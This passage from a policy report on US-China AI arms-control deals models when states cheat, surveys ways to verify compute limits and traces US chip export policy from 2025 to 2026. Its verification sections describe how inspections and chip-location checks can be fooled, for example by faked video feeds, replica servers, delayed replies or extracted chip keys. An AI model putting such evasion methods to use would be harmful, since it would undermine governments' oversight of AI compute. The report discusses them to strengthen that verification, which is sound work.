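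In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. If the second state relies only on its own intelligence, the first keeps its promise when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves both sides by avoiding an arms race or war. G is the gain from being newly armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight on the next period, as before. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. In the model, successful arming also ends the deal, because everyone notices new weapons once they exist.

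Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.2. The deal then holds if the other state detects at least 21 percent of attempts in each period when λ is 0.1, and at least 61 percent when λ is 0.2. Doubling the speed of arming thus nearly triples the required detection rate, which makes a deal harder to sustain for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

Admitting inspectors raises τ. But the more they see, the more tempted their government is to use what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons that exploit a weakness. The inspected state will not accept so much inspection that its rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If a deal needs more monitoring than that, the two states cannot make it.

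Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state would immediately see its rival arming and could respond as quickly as if there had never been a deal. This assumes that keeping the deal doesn't slow the response. A country that had disbanded its training teams during an AI pause would need months to rebuild them, so perfect monitoring would not fully protect it.

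Iraq shows how much harm the trade-off can do. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had concealed programs before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would not limit its forces without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Both sides accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the risk was small. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for thirteen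 years.

Careful rules can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. New START let host countries cover their warheads, as long as each warhead had its own cover, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The rules also applied to the inspectors' equipment, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

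The trade-off is probably not the only reason agreements are rare or lightly monitored. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make rivals more willing to sign. Rivals used to informal understandings add light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expect deception accept intensive inspection as a calculated risk.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how the trade-off works for technology with both civilian and military uses. They consider how easily inspectors can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Both are problems for AI, since laboratories serve customers and train new models on the same chips, and many also work for governments.

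### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirm the results of model tests. The other two checks depend on locating the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies can make the chips.

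Inspectors could already visit data centers, count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

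Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to enforce US export controls that the government could start using within about a year. Video inspections cost less than visits, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed. Auditors can make a feed harder to fake by demanding unpredictable actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Inspectors could also demand that a chip owner deliver specific, randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The number of requests they need depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A 90 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip takes 22 requests if 10 percent are missing and 229 if 1 percent are. The burden on owners is modest because data centers routinely replace failed chips, at about 0.45 percent a year in one fleet of 1,056.

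The cheapest method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

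This method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. An owner can delay replies to hide where a chip is, and an owner with unusually fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier has assumed ordinary network speeds. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can answer for it from anywhere.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these tools could later help monitor an international agreement. But under export controls one government checks another country's customers, whereas a deal would require each side to trust the other's evidence. China would have to rely on security features designed by an American company, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in one of the company's chips.

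### Data centers that nobody declares

Counting known chips is not enough if a government can hide others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. The proposals focus most on monitoring known facilities, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look odd beside a small building. In one test, a classifier using satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A facility with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. The smallest sites are also hard to find in electricity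 records, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power.

Whether a blind spot below 10,000 chips matters depends on what the deal prohibits. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would then need the following times to reach the limits in four of the proposals:

| Prohibited training run (total operations) | Time needed by 10,000 hidden chips |
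|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement) | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ (one other proposal) | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ (two other proposals) | 8 years |

A government could therefore verify the loosest of these limits mostly with satellites, but would need inspectors or informants for the strictest. Better algorithms make verification harder, because a limit has to fall over time to keep covering equally capable models.

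These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace most of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

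### What the chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors must check that no forbidden work is hidden among a large amount of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which a data center records its jobs, proves the record is accurate, and shows that too little unexplained computing time remains for a violation.

At the same assumed speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out such a run, and more than 99 percent at a site with 100,000 chips.

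*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers. The layers are designed for rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but rivals cannot yet rely on them | Replacing chips that are not secure | The supplier may have built in a backdoor |
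| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Mostly still to be built | Making and installing devices, and for the strongest versions redesigning nearby hardware | Technical and security problems remain |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate total activity, and secure computers rerun parts of the declared work | Mostly still to be built | Sensors and a separate cluster that both sides trust | A cheat may design code and data to pass the rerun |
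| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Usable soon | Low | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Usable soon | Low | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | In use for other purposes | Existing agencies can do it | Others cannot easily check the findings |

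Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers are ready sooner but are hard to measure. The people involved would also need legal protection, since an American who gave Chinese inspectors a laboratory's secrets could be committing economic espionage, and China widened its counterespionage law in 2023.

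*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between an entire cluster and the outside world. This would remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, which is one of the hardest requirements to meet in other designs. The recordings would provide raw evidence about declared computing but would not reveal hidden chips.

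On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and stresses that the methods differ in maturity. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries could agree on a text, although the text commits neither government.

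If Washington and Beijing exchanged test results for their AI models, each would want to know that the other had tested the model it uses. Software can run in a sealed part of a chip so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a state's attempt to break in. Testing methods are also immature, so even a genuine result may not show that a model is safe.

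Commitments on military AI are even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years of serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations is one of the harder commitments to verify.

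### Telling compliance from cheating

A week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advised Washington to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has nothing outsiders can measure as they can a warship's tonnage, so they cannot tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules. It cites as warnings Japan, which left the interwar naval treaties and built freely after its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge weapons program.

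Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention are not examples of inspections failing. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so there was nothing to detect. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a scientist defected in 1989. The convention shows the risk of signing a ban without any means of checking compliance, and the AI understandings of 2024 to 2026 also lack such means.

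R Street's main point is stronger for some activities than for others. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for months leaves physical traces, but a small team that finds a better training method may leave none, and its work looks much like permitted safety research. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, acknowledges in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI activity is hard to separate from dangerous activity.

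AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work on site at each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. AI companies already record most of this, so the scheme needs no new technology. Inspectors could also ask staff about an experiment's purpose, which power monitoring cannot reveal. Scher and Thiergart also emphasize that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist.

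The proposal would largely answer R Street, at least for known laboratories, but it is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security. New START's inspectors counted covered objects, while these inspectors would read the designs. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak through staff turnover and espionage, so inspection would expose little more. If so, the trade-off is milder than it looks. But a resident inspector could also recruit informants and learn how to sabotage a data center. The leading country would reveal more than it learned, and Washington has accused Chinese companies of stealing American models. Neither government seems likely to accept such access before a serious AI accident.

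Detecting violations is also of little use if the government does not respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. American officials dated Russia's first tests of a missile banned by the INF Treaty to 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

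### The law that inspectors need

New START's inspectors went to military bases, which a president controls as commander in chief. AI inspectors would need access to private companies' data centers and offices. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a president's promise to China would not remove that protection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry.

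The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for routine inspections of industry, bound the United States from April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing act only in October 1998. The act lets the government require companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors, and an executive order made the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining warrants, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. International inspectors did not visit American companies until 2000.

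The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, sets out the inspection procedure. The government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can seek an administrative warrant, which a judge must issue promptly if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and was selected under the treaty's procedures. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Willfully obstructing an authorized inspection is unlawful.

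An AI law could copy much of this, but three of its provisions would cause trouble:

- Inspections do not cover research data unless the convention requires it. For AI, records of research and training would be the main evidence.
- Probable cause is a high standard for a suspicion that may rest on a satellite image or a secret informant. A judge might refuse the warrant that Beijing was waiting for.
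- The president may deny any inspection that he decides could threaten national security. Presidents could say that of almost any leading AI laboratory, and China would surely demand the same right.

The last provision would make access as discretionary as a sanctions waiver. The convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No country has ever requested one, so nobody knows how a president would use the exception. Congress could narrow the exception for AI, for example by letting the president delay an inspection or move it to another part of a site but not cancel it.

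The Chinese Communist Party can order a company to admit foreign inspectors and later reverse that order. A US statute requiring companies to admit inspectors would therefore give Beijing more lasting access than Beijing could give Washington, unless the deal made American obligations depend on continued access in China.

### What a deal can check without a statute

Companies can consent to inspections without any law. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 call by AI company employees for tools to pace AI development. But a company can withdraw its consent, and one refusal among the leading laboratories would leave a gap in inspections. Consent would also depend on what foreign competitors did. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed a pause only if laboratories in several countries stop together under effective verification.

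Satellites can photograph data centers without anyone's permission. Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to find sites that house about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. The two governments could also exchange lists of their large data centers and check them against such images. This would help verify a limit on the number or power of large data centers, but not on what happens inside them.

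In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which their satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Both then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on data-center power would similarly encourage companies to get more training out of each megawatt, and it would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for them.

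In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the U.S. Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on stronger verification rules in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test verification methods at one data center in each country, with the owners' consent, before either government agrees to any limits.

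## Access to AI chips by regulation and by negotiated licence

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the US government has some control over who can buy them. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it used that control first through general rules, then through negotiated deals, then through rules again, often for the same chips. This allows a closer comparison of rules and deals than treaties and waivers do.

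### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarizes:

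- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt.
- About 120 countries could import a capped number of chips. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through 2027, and a government could double it by agreeing to American security terms.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could import none.

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and did not need approval from anyone outside the executive branch. It gave companies 120 days from publication, until May 15, to comply with most of the rule, and a year for a few parts. Nvidia campaigned against the caps, and the European Commission objected because they covered 17 of the EU's 27 members.

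The Trump administration abandoned the AI diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal rescission took another eighteen months.

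Until then the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, and exporters could not be sure which older controls still applied. One of them, from 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law (2026) attributes doubt about this requirement to the rollback. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed only on May 31, 2026, that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

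### Deals with the Gulf

Trump toured the Gulf in the week his administration dropped the rule. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and that Saudi Arabia received a comparable arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. The Emirati deal, brokered by Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, lifted restrictions on a technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. The Biden administration had required the same company to remove its Huawei equipment and accept strict security conditions.

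Bauerle Danzman adds that around the same time, an investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs bought $2 billion of a digital currency from World Liberty Financial. Trump, Witkoff and their sons are among that company's founders. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

No chips could ship under the agreements until BIS licensed the exports. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for Tahnoon's company, G42, and the same number for the Saudi company Humain. That was far below the yearly figure announced in May.

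Other countries also had to bargain. South Korea had been exempt under the Diffusion Rule, but according to Bauerle Danzman, it now faces conditions that include investing in American data centers, and Commerce Department officials cite the Gulf deals as the template.

### Fifteen percent, then twenty-five

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. In August Trump let Nvidia and AMD resume such sales if they gave the Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. He had asked for 20 percent but settled for less after talks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

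This bargain had a weak legal basis. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. The administration never published a rule requiring the payment. These legal problems hardly mattered, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

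In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 percent share. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the legal route his officials found this time. On January 13, 2026, BIS issued a rule that allowed the sales. The next day Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and chips bound for China first enter the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and Nvidia pays the tariff. They then leave under an export licence. The government thus collects its share through an import tariff, which a president can impose with authority from Congress, rather than through an export tax, which no one can legally impose.

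A court might still decide that the tariff is in effect an export tax. But Nvidia and AMD, which would have the clearest grounds to sue, both wanted the sales and so may not challenge it.

Under the January rule, BIS would review applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters had to show that American customers would have enough chips and that buyers would not give prohibited users remote access. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes.

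### Where the H200s went

In May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. No chips had arrived by the time Trump flew home, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Beijing also required its own approval for the chips and was withholding it.

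Beijing let in the first H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy outside the mainland. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking most deliveries a month later.

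By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips at an illustrative $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales or the estimate of the stock is too high.

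Chinese companies wanted more chips. By late October, a mainland price quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times the price a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume.

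### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centers. BIS released a rule to limit this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

BIS controls goods, and the law firm Gibson Dunn had questioned whether it has authority to regulate services that foreigners provide, such as renting out computing power. The November rule therefore applies to the chip. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of speed, or about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 each. The requirement still applies after the sale, so an owner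 who later takes on a large Chinese customer also needs a licence.

Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. All five had been in the capped group under the Diffusion Rule, so in less than two years they had faced a cap, then no cap, then a licence requirement.

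The rule includes statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, some of which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who built data centers during the eighteen months of uncertainty may therefore learn that the government thinks they needed a licence at the time.

The official BIS (2026) announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. Meanwhile, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to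 Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither statement identified a promise that the United States had broken. After the Beijing summit, the American trade representative had said that the two sides did not discuss chip controls. As with the unwritten nuclear cuts of 1991, no text could settle whether a breach had occurred.

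Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). That gave them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump himself. But Trump could have stopped the curbs and did not, so his friendship with Xi was no guarantee against new restrictions, even while both men were in office.

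### How much a regulation binds

| Measure | Who decided | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS under Biden | Export Control Reform Act | BIS dropped it after four months |
| Gulf agreements, May 2025 | Trump and his envoy | Export licences under the same act | BIS licensed part of the promised chips |
| 15 percent share, August 2025 | Trump, after talks with Nvidia | No published rule | Beijing discouraged purchases and few chips sold |
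| H200 sales, December 2025 | Trump; BIS wrote the rule | The same act, plus an import tariff | Beijing let in some chips; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Treasury and the National Security Council | The same act | In force; Beijing threatened countermeasures |

The Diffusion Rule was precise and general, and companies had four months to prepare for it. It still ended sooner than the H200 arrangement, which lasted eleven months from Trump's announcement to the end of shipments.

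Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the public comment and court review that usually slow the repeal of a regulation. The remote-access rule, for example, took effect two months before its public comment period closes on January 19, 2027. When one president's officials can issue a regulation alone, the next president's officials can also revoke it alone. The legal penalty C in the credibility test was therefore close to zero for the Diffusion Rule, as it was for the deals, which made the rule closer to a discretionary deal than to a codified rule.

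Some export regulations do last. The 2022 controls on China have survived a change of president, probably because many politicians in both parties support them. But the January 2026 rule, like a waiver, loosened them without repealing them. It kept the licence requirement for the H200 and changed only how BIS would decide on applications.

### What deal-making costs

Bauerle Danzman argues that deal-making has damaged American credibility. Under Biden, companies and allies could plan around detailed rules with clear legal authority. Once every sale is negotiated, companies gain more from political access than from following the rules. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

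Allies also have less reason to restrict their own sales. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the Netherlands tightened its controls on them in April 2025. Nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up business for a policy that Washington undermines by selling exemptions.

The point about allies is the strongest part of the argument, because export controls depend on other countries' cooperation and those countries can see what Washington sells. The evidence on lobbying is weaker. Nvidia still spends only a few million dollars a year on lobbying, compared with almost $13 billion on research in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so lobbying can hardly have displaced much research.

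The end of the Diffusion Rule suggests that governments can trade away national security commitments established by formal regulations more easily than Bauerle Danzman claims. The Biden-era rules also depended heavily on staff who wanted to enforce them, and Bauerle Danzman describes how the number of such staff has fallen. In January 2026 the administration forced out the head of the BIS office responsible for a ban on Chinese software in cars. The ban is still formally in place, but fewer people are left to enforce it.

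### The case for selling

The administration believes the United States will win the AI race if the rest of the world runs on American technology. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) cites a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware. Washington would also gain leverage over buyers who depend on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the H200 was a generation behind the chips Nvidia still could not sell to China, and that selling it there would keep revenue and jobs in the United States. CNAS, a Washington think tank, replied that the H200 was significantly better than anything China could get at home.

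Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that controls serve Beijing's aims and speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by pushing Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers, even inferior ones. An opinion piece in The Washington Times favors lawful sales of older chips because bans encourage smuggling. It also claims that a single smuggled chip is enough to copy the design, but China's main difficulty is manufacturing advanced chips in large numbers.

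Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controls have worked. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American companies. Both sides could be right, because controls can slow Chinese laboratories now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later.

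The H200 case counts against both arguments for selling chips to China. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H200, China imposed its own. China seems to want self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, and it would rather hold back its own companies than let them become dependent on American chips.

Beijing's refusal makes sense if it doubts that the supply will last. Suppose American chips would be worth 10 a year to China's AI industry over four years and domestic chips 7, and that a forced switch would lose 8 because developers would have to rewrite their software. With a secure supply, American chips are worth 40 over the four years and domestic ones 28. But if there is a 50 percent chance after each year that Washington cuts off the supply, the expected value of starting with American chips falls to about 26.6, so domestic chips are the better choice even though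 they are worth less in every year. Chips already delivered would keep working after a cutoff, so the real loss would be smaller. It is impossible to say how much of Beijing's policy comes from distrust and how much from a plan to build up its own chipmakers in any case.

### Chips for safety

China has sought access to American chips for years, so some people have suggested trading that access for restraint on AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) defines "chips for safety" as a deal in which the United States eases its export controls and China commits to stronger AI safety measures.

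The case for trading chip access for safety commitments starts from the limits of export controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued in The New York Times that the AI race is already tied and that Chinese companies get around the bans by renting foreign data centers, according to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026). If Washington cannot stop China's progress, he wrote, it should work with Beijing on safety instead. A trade would also give China something to lose, because the United States could deliver the chips in stages and stop after a breach.

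Singer thinks Washington should refuse to lift export controls in 2026, as it did in 2024, when the Chinese side came to the Geneva talks hoping to get them removed. He proposes narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, which he considers more realistic than in 2024 because China has begun to invest in safety research. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Even in these talks, Singer would not let either side reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive data.

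McGuire objects that China would use safety talks to catch up. He puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes that Beijing would not accept limits on its ability to close that gap, or would break them if it did. He argues that Washington should tighten its controls until its lead reaches eighteen to twenty-four months. He expects that Beijing would then be worried enough about American AI to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear of American retaliation.

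Under that plan, the United States would be two years ahead, so it would have little reason to accept limits on itself, and Beijing would have little reason to trust it to keep them. McGuire also says that any agreement now would be impossible to verify, but expects China to fear detection later because American AI would by then be far superior. Nobody has shown that better AI models can find a hidden training run.

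The trade also might not make a commitment credible. In the fragile deal described earlier, p × R was 1.04 and the temptation was 3. If chip deliveries were worth as much to China in every period as the rest of the deal, p × R would double to 2.08, still below 3. The chips would also raise the temptation, because a country with more computing power can train a forbidden model faster.

A trade of chips for safety commitments would also be uneven, because delivered chips work for years while China could drop a commitment the next day. Beijing, in turn, would risk Washington ending deliveries as quickly as it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Rented computing power would suit a trade better, since a data center's owner can monitor how a customer uses it and cut off access at once. The remote-access rule has made rented computing power harder to offer, although BIS could still license it.

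China would probably make smaller concessions for chips now, too. With hundreds of thousands of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing is unlikely to give up anything important for permission to buy more. It might value newer chips or chipmaking machines more highly, and its anger over the remote-access rule suggests that it still wants its companies to be able to rent American computing power abroad. Washington has also used up some of its bargaining power. The Congressional Research Service noted that the United States had previously refused to negotiate export controls with Beijing. Washington gave up that position in the H200 deal in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the deal contained no commitment on AI safety.

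*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026), also written for Carnegie, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan calls modest and pragmatic. If each government takes safety measures at home because it wants them anyway, neither has to rely on the other's promise. But parallel action covers only the measures a country would take by itself, so a limit that either side would accept only if its rival did the same still needs a bargain.

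## Ways to make an AI deal harder to break

Suppose the United States and China agree that for two years no company or agency in either country will use more than 10²⁷ operations in a single training run. A hidden site with 10,000 AI chips would need about eight years for a run of that size, and a site with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months. A government could therefore cheat within the two years only by hiding a very large site.

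We can use the same values for the compute cap as for the politically fragile deal described earlier, with a future value (R) of 2.08 and a gain from cheating (T) of 3. The cap then holds if p × (R + C) is at least 3, where p is the chance of detection and C is the penalty.

### Four versions of the cap

In the simplest version, the leaders announce the cap and each side relies on its own intelligence agencies, which catch half of all breaches. The other versions add verification that catches nine in ten, a legal cost of 2, or both. The numbers are illustrative.

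| Version | p | C | p × (R + C) | Holds when T is 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare deal | 0.5 | 0 | 1.04 | No |
| Verification alone | 0.9 | 0 | 1.87 | No |
| Legal cost alone | 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 | No |
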